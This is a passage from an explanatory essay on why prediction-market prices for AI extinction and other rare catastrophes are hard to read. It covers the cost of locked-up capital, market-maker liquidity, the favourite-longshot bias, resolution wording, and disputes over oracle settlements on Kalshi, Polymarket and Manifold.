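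Sincere believers could also have supplied $38,000, but nobody seems to have found one among the large holders, and Neyman thought the idea far-fetched. He also doubted that people were betting on a mistaken resolution, because he expected Polymarket to overrule the cryptocurrency holders who settle its contracts rather than let them declare that the Second Coming had happened. This is a good argument against a 3% chance of error, but it hardly rules out a chance of a few tenths of a per cent. Fear of an error also doesn't easily explain why the price doubled in five weeks and later fell by almost half in one week.

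### How far the price can drift

The effect of the wait is easy to calculate. Let p be a trader's probability that the contract resolves Yes, r the annual return the trader could get elsewhere, and T the number of years until the contract pays. A No share pays 1 − p on average. Money invested elsewhere would grow by a factor of (1 + r)^T in the same time, so the most this trader will pay for a No share is

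(1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

Yes and No together cost 1, so the trader will buy No only if the price of Yes is above

1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

A Yes buyer who wants the same return will pay at most p / (1 + r)^T. Between those two prices, a trader with this belief has no reason to trade.

In early December 2026, T is about 3.07 years for an extinction contract with a deadline of 1 January 2030. At 4% a year, money grows by a factor of 1.128 over that time, so a trader who considers extinction impossible (p = 0) will pay at most 88.7 cents for a No share. That trader has no reason to correct a Yes price anywhere from zero to about 11%.

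| Return wanted per year | Highest uncorrected price, 1-year wait | Deadline of 1 January 2030 | Deadline in 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 52% |
| 4% | 4% | 11% | 94% |
| 10% | 9% | 25% | over 99% |

*All figures assume that the event is impossible.*

Manifold's prices of 5% on the 2030 question and 14% on the 2100 question are both well inside this range. In June 2026, a trader who was certain that humanity would survive could earn about 1.5% a year by buying No on the 2030 question and about 0.2% a year on the 2100 question. Anyone who could earn more elsewhere had no financial reason to push either price down to zero.

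If traders give extinction some probability, the range of possible prices moves up. If they think extinction is 5% likely and require a 4% return, the range runs from 4.4% to 15.8%. The ranges for different beliefs overlap heavily, so a price of 5% is consistent with any believed probability from zero to about 5.6%.

The upper limit is even less informative because nobody can collect a payoff after extinction. A No buyer who cares only about winnings they can spend compares No with a Treasury bill only in futures where humanity survives. No always pays in those futures, so the limit is 11% whether the buyer thinks extinction is impossible or quite likely.

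Mana doesn't earn 4% in a bank, so a Manifold trader who waits gives up the profit on other bets instead. That could be far more than 4% a year for a good trader and nothing for someone with idle mana. The 5% price suggests that at least some No holders are patient enough to accept 1.5% a year, since otherwise Yes buyers would have pushed the price higher.

### Prices far from the deadline on Intrade

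Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added this delay to Manski's model of risk-neutral traders and found that it drives away more traders on one side than on the other. At a price of 5%, a Yes buyer locks up 5 cents a share and a No buyer locks up 95. If money invested elsewhere would grow by a factor of 1.128 during the delay, Yes is worth buying for anyone who thinks the event's probability is above 5.6%. No would be worth buying only for someone who thought the probability was below about minus 7%, which is impossible. For most plausible spreads of belief, the sceptics therefore leave first and the price of an unlikely event rises. The price of a likely event falls, so both move towards 50%.

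They tested this on 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 on Intrade, a now-defunct exchange. For each price, they estimated how often events traded at that price happened. They grouped markets that depended on one another, such as those on the candidates in a single race, which left 597 independent groups.

Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger for prices recorded more than 100 days before the deadline than for later ones, as the model predicts. Page and Clemen concede that traders also learn more as an event approaches, which could by itself make later prices more accurate.

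They also checked whether anyone could have profited from the bias. Buying every contract above 50% and selling every one below it earned 9.55% on average in the later half of their data, but the profit disappeared for a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year. That rate is less extreme than it sounds, because a good trader who makes 2% on each bet and can bet five times a year gives up more than 10% by leaving money tied up for the year.

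The results are less clear for the very low prices that matter for extinction. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody in the model should trade a one-year contract below 5 cents or above 95. People on Intrade did trade at these extremes, and their prices seemed fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suggest that the most patient traders stay in such markets, along with people who like to gamble or want to influence the displayed price. They don't take the apparent accuracy as proof that these prices are reliable. The longest Intrade market in their data lasted only 649 days, so any conclusion about a contract that runs to 2030 (let alone 2100) is an extrapolation.

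### Paying traders to wait

Platforms can reduce this effect by paying interest on the money in a bet. If a platform pays a rate i, a trader who wants a return of r needs only the difference from the contract, and (1 + r) / (1 + i) replaces 1 + r in the formula. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to American users whose balances average at least $250. Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced the scheme with a rate of 4.05%. On a contract ending on 1 January 2030, interest of 3.5% would lower the highest price that traders who want 4% would leave uncorrected for an impossible event from 11% to about 1.5%. For traders who want 10%, that price would fall only from 25% to 17%.

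Evidence from Intrade supports this second, less encouraging calculation. The exchange paid interest at a bank rate on balances above $20,000, but prices far from the deadline were still biased. Page and Clemen suspect that the threshold excluded too many traders, or that traders wanted a much higher return than banks were paying.

Polymarket pays a "holding reward" of 4% a year, but only on selected contracts. Its published list has 13, including the 2028 presidential race and whether Vladimir Putin will leave office before 2027, but not the Second Coming. On the contracts that qualify, the reward removes the whole gap for anyone content with a Treasury bill's return. The company pays the reward from its own money and reserves the right to change the rate or limit the total.

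Platforms could also let traders deposit assets that already earn a return. A trader who backs a bet with Treasury bills keeps the interest on them, which has about the same effect as the platform paying that rate. Traders who would otherwise own shares would benefit more from depositing shares, though these could lose value before the contract ended. Srinivasan (2026), in *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin*, reports that in November 2026 Kalshi's clearing house, which holds traders' deposits, said it would accept US government debt. The change accompanies Kalshi's plans for futures on individual company shares, and it may take longer to help people who bet on events.

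Margin trading goes further, because traders put up only part of the cost of a position. A Kalshi official explained in The Paypers' *Kalshi secures margin trading licence for institutional use* (2026) that hedge funds and other institutions find the current full-payment rule too expensive. Suppose a No buyer on the 2030 contract deposited 20 cents a share and borrowed the rest for free. Traders who wanted 4% a year would then push the price of an impossible event down to about 2.6%. Borrowing costs money, so the real improvement would be smaller.

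In September 2026 Kalshi asked its federal regulator for permission to offer margin on event contracts. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*, notes that only contracts with distant deadlines, which need margin most, would qualify. But The New Republic's *Kalshi Begs Trump Administration for Even More Power* reports that Kalshi would exclude sport and culture, and a contract on the Second Coming would presumably be excluded as culture.

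Manifold relies on the loans described in the previous section. If the free daily loans returned four-fifths of a trader's stake immediately, the highest price that traders wanting 10% a year would leave uncorrected on the 2030 question would fall from 25% to about 6%. In practice the money comes back slowly, and the site's 5% limit on loans against any one market leaves most of a large position locked up. The additional loans cost 0.03% a day, or more than 11% a year, so a trader who borrowed to hold a No share that earns 1.5% would lose money.

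## Thin trading and the overpricing of unlikely events

A trader who thinks 5% is too high for AI extinction needs a lot of mana to bring the price down, even if they are happy to wait until 2030 for a return of 1.5% a year. Pushing it back up takes about a thirtieth as much. The same imbalance affects every cheap contract. Economists have counted how often cheap contracts on ordinary events pay out, and most of their counts suggest that buyers pay too much. An obvious next step would be to mark down the extinction price by the proportion that buyers overpay on ordinary events.

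### What it costs to move a small price

The standard automated market maker follows a logarithmic rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out. If traders have so far bought Y Yes shares and N No shares, the price of Yes is

e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The number b sets the liquidity: the larger it is, the more shares it takes to change the price. From this formula one can work out the cost of any move. Raising the price from p to a higher price p′ costs

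b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′))

and lowering it from p to a lower price p′ costs

b × ln(p / p′)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only the starting and final prices matter, so a trader saves nothing by splitting a purchase into small pieces.

Suppose b is 1,000 mana and the price is 2%. Raising it to 5% costs 0.031b, or 31 mana, and the buyer gets about 947 Yes shares. A sceptic who wants the price back at 2% has to buy 947 No shares at between 0.95 and 0.98 mana each, which costs 0.916b, or 916 mana. If the event doesn't happen, the shares pay 947 mana and the sceptic makes 31 mana, a total return of 3.4%. With a deadline at the start of 2030, that is about 1.1% a year.

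Even this assumes that the sceptic is certain to win. A sceptic who believes the true chance is 2% could lose all 916 mana, and expects to make only 12 on average, or 1.3%.

The return gets worse as the price approaches zero:

| Price movement | Stake | Profit if the event doesn't happen | Total return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% to 2% | 0.916b | 0.031b | 3.4% |
| 5% to 1% | 1.609b | 0.041b | 2.6% |
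| 1% to 0.1% | 2.303b | 0.009b | 0.4% |

No finite amount of money would bring the price to exactly zero, and all sceptics together could earn at most 0.051b, or 51 mana in this example, by pushing it down from 5%.

Adding liquidity doesn't reduce the imbalance, because the liquidity parameter, b, cancels out of the return. According to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, a larger pool makes it harder for one person to skew the price temporarily with a big bet. But an error already in the price also takes a larger bet to correct. Manifold's 2022 *Guide to Market Types* advised users to check that a price was roughly right before adding liquidity.

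Manifold uses the formula described in the first section, which its *Maniswap* sets out, rather than Hanson's rule. In that section's example pool, pushing the price from 5% down to 2% would take about 1,151 mana and earn 38, a return of 3.3%. Anyone could then restore the price to 5% for 38 mana. The Guide describes a refinement that weights the two sides by the opening probability the market's creator chose. For a market opened at 5%, the return on the same move is 3.2%.

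The formulas agree so closely because the imbalance comes from the prices themselves. On an order book like Kalshi's, as on any automated market maker, anyone who pushes a price from 5% to 2% has to buy No at between 95 and 98 cents, which returns between 2% and 5.3% if the event doesn't happen.

A sceptic with enough money would eventually win this sort of contest, because they get their stake back each time, while the trader who keeps raising the price loses 31 mana per attempt. Traders who already own Yes shares can also lower the price by selling them, which frees up money. So the imbalance explains how a price that is too high can persist, but it doesn't establish that cheap contracts are overpriced.

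### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Testing whether traders overprice unlikely events requires contracts that have finished. Horse-race bettors tend to pay too much for outsiders and too little for likely winners, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues looked for it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's first years up to April 2025. They kept contracts that had been open for at least a day and had attracted at least $1,000, and dropped those whose final buying and selling prices were more than 20 cents apart. For each contract they took the last price before closing and, where there had been enough trading, the price at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days.

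Most of these markets were small. The median amount staked on a contract, counting both sides, was $8,982, and the median trade was $35.

Contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their purchase price on average, after fees. Contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. A small gap between price and frequency can mean a large loss on a low-priced contract. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is only two percentage points too high, but its buyers lose 40% of their money on average. A 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time is underpriced by three points, yet earns its buyers only about 3%.

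The interest traders give up while their money is tied up can't explain the overpricing here, because at 4% a year, the 95 cents spent on a No share would earn only about a tenth of a cent in ten days.

Thin trading doesn't fully explain the bias either. Bürgi and colleagues divided the contracts into five groups by trading volume and found the bias in all of them. It was strongest in the group with the least trading, but among the other four, more volume didn't reliably mean less bias. The bias also didn't reliably shrink as individual trades got larger. It appeared in every year, though it seemed weaker in the first months of 2025.

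Their explanation combines disagreement, fees and a tendency to overestimate small chances. In their model, traders disagree about how likely each event is. Those with the most extreme beliefs accept existing offers ("takers"), while the rest post their own offers and wait ("makers"). Takers therefore pay more, and during this period they also paid a fee that was a larger share of the price on cheap contracts. This fits the finding that takers lost 31% on their average contract and makers about 10%.

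Disagreement and fees alone don't explain the data, however, because makers lost money on cheap contracts too. If traders' beliefs were right on average, makers should have profited most from these contracts, buying them at a good price from people with extreme views. The model reproduces the makers' losses only if the average belief lies about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%.

Bürgi and colleagues call this bias modest, and it is modest for events with a middling chance of happening. If the true chance were 40%, the average belief would be 40.9%. But if the true chance were 2%, the average belief would be 6.3%, more than three times the true chance.

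Such a large error ought to attract people who want to profit from it. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, often within days. The paper suggests three reasons why competition had not eliminated this profit: the markets were too small for professional investors, the returns on individual contracts varied enormously, and traders may not have known about the pattern.

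Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found a similar pattern in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Traders buy too much Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Market makers profit from this, which helps cover their losses to better-informed traders. Extinction contracts seem likely to attract the same overbuying, since Yes is the dramatic outcome and they have always settled No.

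### Long shots on Polymarket

Polymarket provides more evidence, but it is much less clear-cut. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They defined long shots as shares bought for less than 10 cents and calculated the return each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the contract resolved.

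Among these purchases, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe examined the long shots bought by people who had posted an offer and waited for a seller, limited to those with a price available about five minutes, an hour and a day later. These purchases cost $64.6 million in total. At later trading prices, they had gained 4.9% after five minutes, 7.0% after an hour and 6.6% after a day, but held to resolution they lost 36.3% (95% confidence interval 12% to 61%).

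This seems to be good evidence for the resale theory from the previous section, though buyers may not have been able to realize the gains in practice. A buyer who posts an offer pays the lower of the two quoted prices, and a later trade may take place at the higher one, so the shares can appear to gain value even when neither quote has moved. The subset also leaves out more than 60% of the money spent on long shots through posted offers.

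The results for all long shots depend on how one takes the average:

- **By money spent.** Long shots lost 19.3%, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%.
- **By contract.** They lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally, with a fairly narrow interval from 4.2% to 8.4%.
- **By event.** They gained 4.1% when contracts on the same event, such as all the candidates in an election, were combined and every event counted equally.

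Returns were worse on events with many contracts and on events where people spent a lot. The average weighted by money measures the return per dollar spent on long shots. None of these averages is obviously the right one for judging a single contract about extinction.

Buyers of these long shots paid an average of 1.17 cents a share, and few of the shares cost close to 5 cents. About 0.94% of the shares paid out, so the 19.3% loss came from a difference of less than a quarter of a percentage point between the average price and the payout rate.

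Returns also differed by topic. Political long shots lost 46% of the money spent on them, and financial ones lost 72%. Sports long shots gained 18%, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true return could be almost anything. If people misjudge small probabilities in the same way on every topic, the bias should have appeared in sports, which had more contracts than any other category.

Bets on long shots still lost money when there was more trading. They lost 28.7% in the quarter of the data with the most previous trading, and between 4% and 7% in the other three quarters. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest this fits a theory in which prices underreact to the information in a large number of bets. Popular topics may also attract more people who bet for fun.

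Asterisk measured accuracy rather than losses on long shots, and found that higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets lasting at least 90 days. Extinction contracts last far longer than that, so the finding is mildly encouraging about the accuracy of Manifold's most heavily traded one. But it comes from real-money markets on events whose outcomes people could check afterwards.

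One of the Polymarket comparisons suggests that the need to lock up cash, discussed in the previous section, isn't the whole explanation for overpriced long shots. On some events with several possible winners, Polymarket lets sellers use the same dollar to back shares in all of them, so betting against a long shot takes less cash. If cash were the main obstacle, buyers' losses on long shots should have been smaller on these events. By money spent, they were 25.8%, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. The two groups contain different events, so this doesn't show that sharing cash makes the overpricing worse.

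### How the bias changes before the deadline

A contract on AI extinction still has three years to run, whereas most of the contracts in these studies were much closer to their end. Two studies from 2026 reach rather different conclusions about how the bias changes as a deadline approaches.

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on the daily high temperature in ten cities. Each day's market usually divides the possible temperatures into 7 to 11 ranges, exactly one of which wins. The data cover 2,189 markets between December 2025 and July 2026. They took prices at intervals from 48 hours to one hour before the day's peak temperature and compared them with the results.

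Forty-eight hours before the peak, temperature ranges priced at up to 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points. The error shrank as the peak approached, and between nine and three hours beforehand these ranges were slightly underpriced. The interest traders forgo over two days is too small to explain this pattern. Qiu and Qiu suggest that traders spread their attention over many unlikely temperatures while the forecast is uncertain, and stop considering them once it becomes clearer.

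Prices for likely temperatures were off by much more, and in the opposite direction from a favourite-longshot bias, which underprices likely outcomes. Six hours before the peak, temperature ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents were about 10 points too expensive.

The overpricing of unlikely temperatures was also too small to exploit. Qiu and Qiu measured it in data up to May, then tested a simple strategy on July's markets, spending $10 on No whenever a low-priced temperature range traded 30 to 48 hours ahead. Of the 11,924 bets, 97.8% won, but the strategy lost 0.13% before fees, so these ranges were priced about right in July. The test covers only one month, one kind of weather contract, and bets placed at most two days ahead.

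Sports contracts on Kalshi behave almost in the opposite way. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million trades on American basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Prices matched results closely between four hours and half an hour before the end of trading, but not in the last ten minutes, when ice hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi thinks traders with losing positions may be paying extra to get out of them, though the data can't rule out other causes.

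Long shots are overpriced early in weather markets and late in sports markets, and neither pattern necessarily holds for a deadline three years away. The closest evidence is Page and Clemen's Intrade study, which found more bias far from the deadline.

### Marking down a price of 5%

Someone who has read only the Kalshi study might correct Manifold's 5% extinction price to 2%. They would reason that cheap contracts lose 60% of their cost, so a share that costs 5 cents pays out 2 cents on average, and events priced at 5% must therefore happen about 2% of the time.

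The arithmetic is already shaky for an ordinary contract. The 60% loss is an average over everything from 1 to 10 cents, and the very cheapest contracts probably lose the largest share of their price. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to all the Yes prices in their data, and that line gives a frequency of about 3.4% at 5 cents. The Polymarket results give a still wider range:

| Basis for the correction | Return on long shots | Frequency implied by a price of 5% |
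| --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket finance, by money spent | −72% | 1.4% |
| Kalshi, contracts up to 10 cents | −60% | 2.0% |
| Polymarket politics, by money spent | −46% | 2.7% |
| Polymarket, subset with later prices | −36% | 3.2% |
| Polymarket, by money spent | −19% | 4.0% |
| Polymarket, by contract | −6% | 4.7% |
| Polymarket, by event | +4% | 5.2% |

For a contract on next month's inflation, one could at least choose the row with the most similar contracts, but no row has contracts similar to one on extinction.

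The correction could still apply to extinction if the bias depends on traders rather than events. If people overestimate small chances of rain, rate cuts and election upsets, they probably overestimate a small chance of extinction too. This is a fair reason to suspect that some of the 5% is bias, but we can't tell how much, because the size of the bias varies widely between topics and traders who want a usable payoff also pull the extinction price down. The Kalshi model doesn't help this close to zero. It implies an average belief of 4.5% about an impossible event, so an average belief of 5% would correspond to a true chance of only about 0.5%. The model's straight-line bias was meant to fit prices across the whole scale, and it isn't reliable for such a fine distinction.

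Researchers could work out the corrections in the table because they could look up which contracts had paid out. Nobody can do that for extinction, so even a long record of extinction contracts couldn't be used to check their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events.

Suppose a platform lists twenty extinction contracts, one after another, each priced at 5%. If that price is right, humanity has about a 36% chance of surviving them all. A researcher who survives to check the record will find twenty contracts priced at 5% and none that resolved Yes, exactly as they would if the true chance had been 0.1% each time. The contracts therefore always look overpriced to whoever is there to check, even if they were priced correctly or too low. One might argue that survival is itself some evidence against a very high risk, but a calibration chart can't show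 whether survivors can infer this.

Researchers could try to compare prices with outcomes for smaller AI disasters, which would leave survivors to make the comparison, but this would be slow. They would need about 300 contracts on unrelated events to tell reliably whether events priced at 5% happen 5% of the time or only 2%. Contracts on AI catastrophes tend to have deadlines years away, and most concern versions of the same few dangers.

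### A 3% contract that paid out

Low-priced contracts can also be underpriced. When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it ran weekly questions about vaccinations and COVID-19 cases. One was whether German cases would be above 35,000 for the week ending 28 December 2021. Asterisk reports that it was trading at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and that it resolved Yes. Markets of this kind attracted about $8,000 each on average.

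Insider trading is a more general reason a long shot might be underpriced. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* covers bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. These bets won 14% of the time across Polymarket but 25% in political markets, which the group treats as a warning sign of inside information. Without the bets' average price, it is hard to say whether 25% was better than the win rate their prices implied. The cheapest political contracts were still a bad buy for everyone else, given the 46% loss in the Polymarket data.

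The Omicron contract can't show that Kalshi's prices were too low in general, or even that this one was. Events with a 3% chance sometimes happen. Among 33 unrelated contracts correctly priced at 3%, the chance that at least one pays out is 63%. Asterisk also picked this example because the price was so far from the outcome, and the many 3% contracts that expired worthless don't get written about.

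A low price in a thin market is weak reassurance. A reader in December 2021 could not have foreseen what was about to happen from prices based on a few thousand dollars of trading, and a new variant could have made the prices for several countries wrong at once. Averages such as those from Kalshi and Polymarket can hide this kind of error. If ten of a hundred contracts priced at 3% depend on the same new variant, the hundred may look overpriced for years before those ten pay out in the same week.

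## What the contract's wording and its referee add to the price

Kalshi could settle its contract on German COVID-19 cases by looking up a number. For contracts on larger disasters, a referee usually has to decide whether what happened fits the wording, and the platform pays according to that decision.

The referee can go wrong in two ways. Let β be the chance that the event happens but the contract doesn't settle as Yes, and ε the chance that it settles as Yes although the event didn't happen. If the event has probability p, the chance of a Yes settlement is

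p(1 − β) + (1 − p)ε

Leaving aside the other distortions, this is what a Yes share is worth. Suppose p is 0.5%, ε is 1% and β is zero. The price should then be about 1.5%, and two thirds of it comes from the chance of a false Yes. The same 1% error hardly matters for a likely event:

| Probability of the event | Price if ε = 1% and β = 0 | Part of the price due to error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50.5% | 1% |
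| 5% | 6.0% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 67% |
| 0.05% | 1.05% | 95% |

Anyone who knew both error rates could correct the price by subtracting ε from it and dividing the result by 1 − β − ε. But nobody publishes ε for a contract, and it must vary a lot, from almost nothing for a presidential election to several per cent for a loosely worded question.

For extinction, β is close to 1, because no one would be left to settle the contract. The first term of the formula nearly disappears, and the price is roughly (1 − p)ε, the chance that humanity survives and the referee declares it extinct anyway. This price falls as extinction becomes more likely. If ε is 1%, a Yes share is worth 0.99% of its payout to a trader who puts extinction at 1%, and only 0.5% to one who puts it at 50%.

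The creator of Manifold's question on extinction from any cause wrote that it should resolve Yes if nobody is alive, but could not promise that anyone would be able to resolve it. Martin Randall, who created the AI question, replied that nobody could guarantee a No resolution either, since a lot could happen before 2030.

False settlements probably explain very little of the 5% price on Randall's question. With β at 1, ε would have to be at least 5%, which means at least a 5% chance that Randall declares humanity extinct while traders are still alive. A prank or a stolen account could cause this, but even a chance of one in a thousand seems high. Users who simply give their opinion also ignore β, so they can hold the price well above (1 − p)ε. False settlements matter more for disasters with survivors, who can disagree about what happened.

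### Which disasters count as extinction

Manifold's question about extinction from any cause resolves No if even one person survives. It borrows its definition from Metaculus, which counts a survivor only if the entities operating Metaculus know about them. A family in a sealed shelter that nobody had heard of would therefore not prevent a Yes. This could matter only if the operators were not human, since human operators would themselves be survivors.

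Some forecasting tournaments instead count a population below 5,000 as extinction. If only three thousand people survived, in shelters, the answer would be Yes there and No on Manifold. Other questions set a minimum number of deaths. Manifold's question about AI killing more than 5% of humans requires about 400 million deaths, and its *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* requires one million, adding separate incidents together if they occur within 365 days. Without a time limit, fatal accidents spread over many years could eventually reach the threshold for a catastrophe.

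The rogue AI question also has the strictest rules on cause. It excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI was only a tool, such as deaths in war. It also excludes incidents whose operators knew of the risk and ignored it, which could rule out the disaster people have in mind. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. If one of their systems later killed a million people, a literal-minded referee could decide that the operators had known of the risk and that the deaths therefore didn't count.

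| What the question requires | Everyone is uploaded to computers and no bodies remain | 3,000 people survive in shelters | Terrorists kill everyone with a virus designed by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No human alive, any cause | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans, any cause | Yes, if uploads aren't counted | Yes | Yes |
| AI wipes out humanity | Unclear | No, read literally | Unclear |
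| AI kills over 5% of humans | Unclear | Yes, if AI was the cause | Unclear |
| Rogue AI kills a million | Unclear | Yes, if AI acted unexpectedly and on its own | No |

The virus is probably the most important of these cases, because many people who worry about AI worry about this. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI acting alone kills over 5% of humanity, and a 2% chance that terrorists do it with AI's help. If the trader thinks the question's creator is as likely as not to count the second case, a Yes share is worth 2% of its payout, and half of that value depends on how the creator interprets "cause".

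Lowering the death toll that a contract requires means survivors can settle it, so β falls, but they may settle it wrongly. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. After a much worse pandemic, with rumours that someone had used AI to make the virus, a referee could easily blame AI for a natural disease. For all these reasons, differently worded questions should have different prices, though wording doesn't explain every inconsistency. On the rogue AI question, eight traders put a 3% chance on a million deaths before 2030, less than the 5% on extinction.

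### Polymarket's nuclear detonation contract

On 3 March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Polymarket posted on X that its market showed a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation by the end of the year. The market, "Nuclear weapon detonation by…?", had separate contracts for 31 March, 30 June and the end of 2026. Traders had put more than $847,000 into it, according to The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market after it draws nearly $850K*. Struct's *nuclear weapon detonation by march 31* lists 1,014 traders and $761,000 for the 31 March contract.

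The journalist David Sirota wrote that Polymarket was monetizing a nuclear attack while people suspected government insiders of betting on military decisions. TAG24's *Polymarket takes down shocking bet on nuclear detonation after widespread condemnation* reported that over seven million people saw the post. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reported that Polymarket had deleted its own post and removed the market from its site by early the next morning.

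The contract's rules, as given on Struct's page, cover any nuclear explosion on Earth or in space, including tests and accidents. They exclude only duds, fake weapons and dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Polymarket had used the same definition in 2025, so the broad wording wasn't a mistake made in the first days of a war. Both the critics and Polymarket's supporters still mostly discussed the contract as a bet on nuclear war.

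The 22% was therefore a price on any nuclear explosion, and the price alone doesn't show how much of it reflected the risk of an attack. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons again, and a trader could have bought Yes because of that announcement while thinking an attack was almost impossible. The price implied about an 11% chance of an attack if traders thought a test or accident was equally likely, and far less if they thought tests were much more likely.

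One might still treat 22% as a ceiling on the chance of an attack, since every successful attack is also a detonation. That is reasonable as a rough guide, but two of the distortions from earlier sections affect it:

- **Locked-up money.** With ten months to go, traders who wanted 4% a year and believed the chance was about 19% had no reason to push the price below 22%.
- **The value of winnings.** After a test in the desert, Yes holders collect their money as usual. After a nuclear war they might not, or might have little use for dollars. A trader who thinks about this gives tests more weight than attacks.

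The market had three deadlines, so its prices also indicate when traders thought a detonation was most likely. A screenshot that circulated the same day showed the 30 June contract at 17%. If that price and the 22% were both right, the chance of a detonation was 17% in the first four months and about 6% in the following six, provided none had happened by then. Traders therefore saw most of the risk as coming soon, which suggests that the war was moving the price. They may still have been pricing in tests, since a war might also prompt a country to test a weapon.

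Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026* excludes tests and accidents. It stood at 5% in April and had fallen to 2% by May. The 17-point gap between 22% and April's 5% doesn't isolate the effect of including tests and accidents, because the 22% price dates from the opening days of the war and the 5% price from over a month later. Only about 50 people had traded on Manifold's question, and they were betting points rather than money.

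Removing the market doesn't seem to have cancelled the bets. Accrue's *Nuclear weapon detonation by March 31* shows the earliest contract as resolved, with No worth 100 cents. 404 Media found it odd that Polymarket had erased the page when many older, finished markets are still on the site. With the page gone, anyone who checks Polymarket's forecasting record from its own site will miss this market.

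Dustin Gouker, a prediction-market analyst, told a reporter that learning the probability of a nuclear attack had some small use, but not enough to justify letting people speculate on it. Even that use is doubtful here, because the contract didn't measure that probability. A contract limited to attacks would have been more informative and presumably more offensive.

### How token holders settle a contract

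Polymarket leaves most disputed settlements to UMA, an outside system run by the holders of a cryptocurrency of the same name. It works in three steps:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond.
2. If nobody challenges the proposal, it becomes final.
3. If somebody does, UMA holders who have deposited their tokens vote on the outcome, and the majority decides.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges they observed were to proposals submitted before the time set for settlement. A vote can easily correct such mistakes, but the system has no way to overturn a vote that is itself wrong.

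In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract with about $7 million of trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. A user proposed settling it as Yes, although there was no qualifying agreement. Another user challenged the proposal, but the voters who decide disputes upheld the Yes settlement. Everyone who had correctly bet on No lost their stake.

Low-priced contracts are more attractive to anyone who hopes to corrupt the vote on their outcome. When Polymarket's Second Coming contract traded at 2.1%, a false Yes would have paid holders of Yes shares 48 times what their shares were worth. Nobody could have bought every share at that price, but a buyer wouldn't have needed them all. A similar fraud on a contract priced at 60% would less than double the buyer's money.

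The main deterrent to dishonest voting is that a scandal would make UMA tokens less valuable. Liu and colleagues note that this loss doesn't depend on how much a voter can gain from a particular contract, and doesn't compensate the traders who were cheated. They propose that voters in each dispute deposit at least as much as a dishonest result could earn, and that anyone willing to post a bond can appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can confiscate dishonest voters' deposits. The system would have to pay voters for taking part. In a simulation using Polymarket's and UMA's records, 99% of the disputes the system accepted needed rewards of at most about $120 under the baseline assumptions.

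An older platform, Augur, relies on repeated challenges. As Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2018), in *Augur*, describe it, token holders back an outcome with their tokens, and challengers must put up more to overturn it. If the first reporter stakes 100 tokens on Yes, a challenger needs 200 on No. Reversing that takes another 300 on Yes, and the next reversal takes 600. Once a successful challenge exceeds 2.5% of all tokens, the currency splits into separate versions, one for each possible outcome, and every holder must choose one. (One of the outcomes is "invalid", for questions that turn out to be ambiguous.)

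Peterson and colleagues expect holders to choose the true outcome because future traders will only use a platform that settles correctly, so the other versions will become worthless. This argument is reasonable for a market on an election, but after an extinction there would be no future traders, and the truthful version would be worth as little as the rest. The incentive could weaken even earlier, because a voter who expects civilization to collapse next month has little reason to protect the value of a token.

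Bettors can also put pressure on the source that the referee relies on. In March 2026 Polymarket had contracts on the date of Iran's first successful missile strike on Israel, and an intercepted missile didn't count. Emanuel Fabian of *The Times of Israel* reported that a missile had struck on 10 March. Bettors who needed the missile to have been intercepted demanded that he change the story, and one with $900,000 at stake threatened his life, according to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*.

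A strict referee can also be wrong without being dishonest. In 2006 TradeSports, Intrade's sister exchange, had a contract on whether North Korea would fire a test missile that left its airspace by the end of July. North Korea launched several missiles that month, which landed in the Sea of Japan. But the contract's rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which hadn't given it in the form TradeSports wanted, so TradeSports settled the contract as No. Traders who had bought Yes were right about the missiles but lost their money, which is an example of β from an event that killed no one.

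### Refunds after the death of Khamenei

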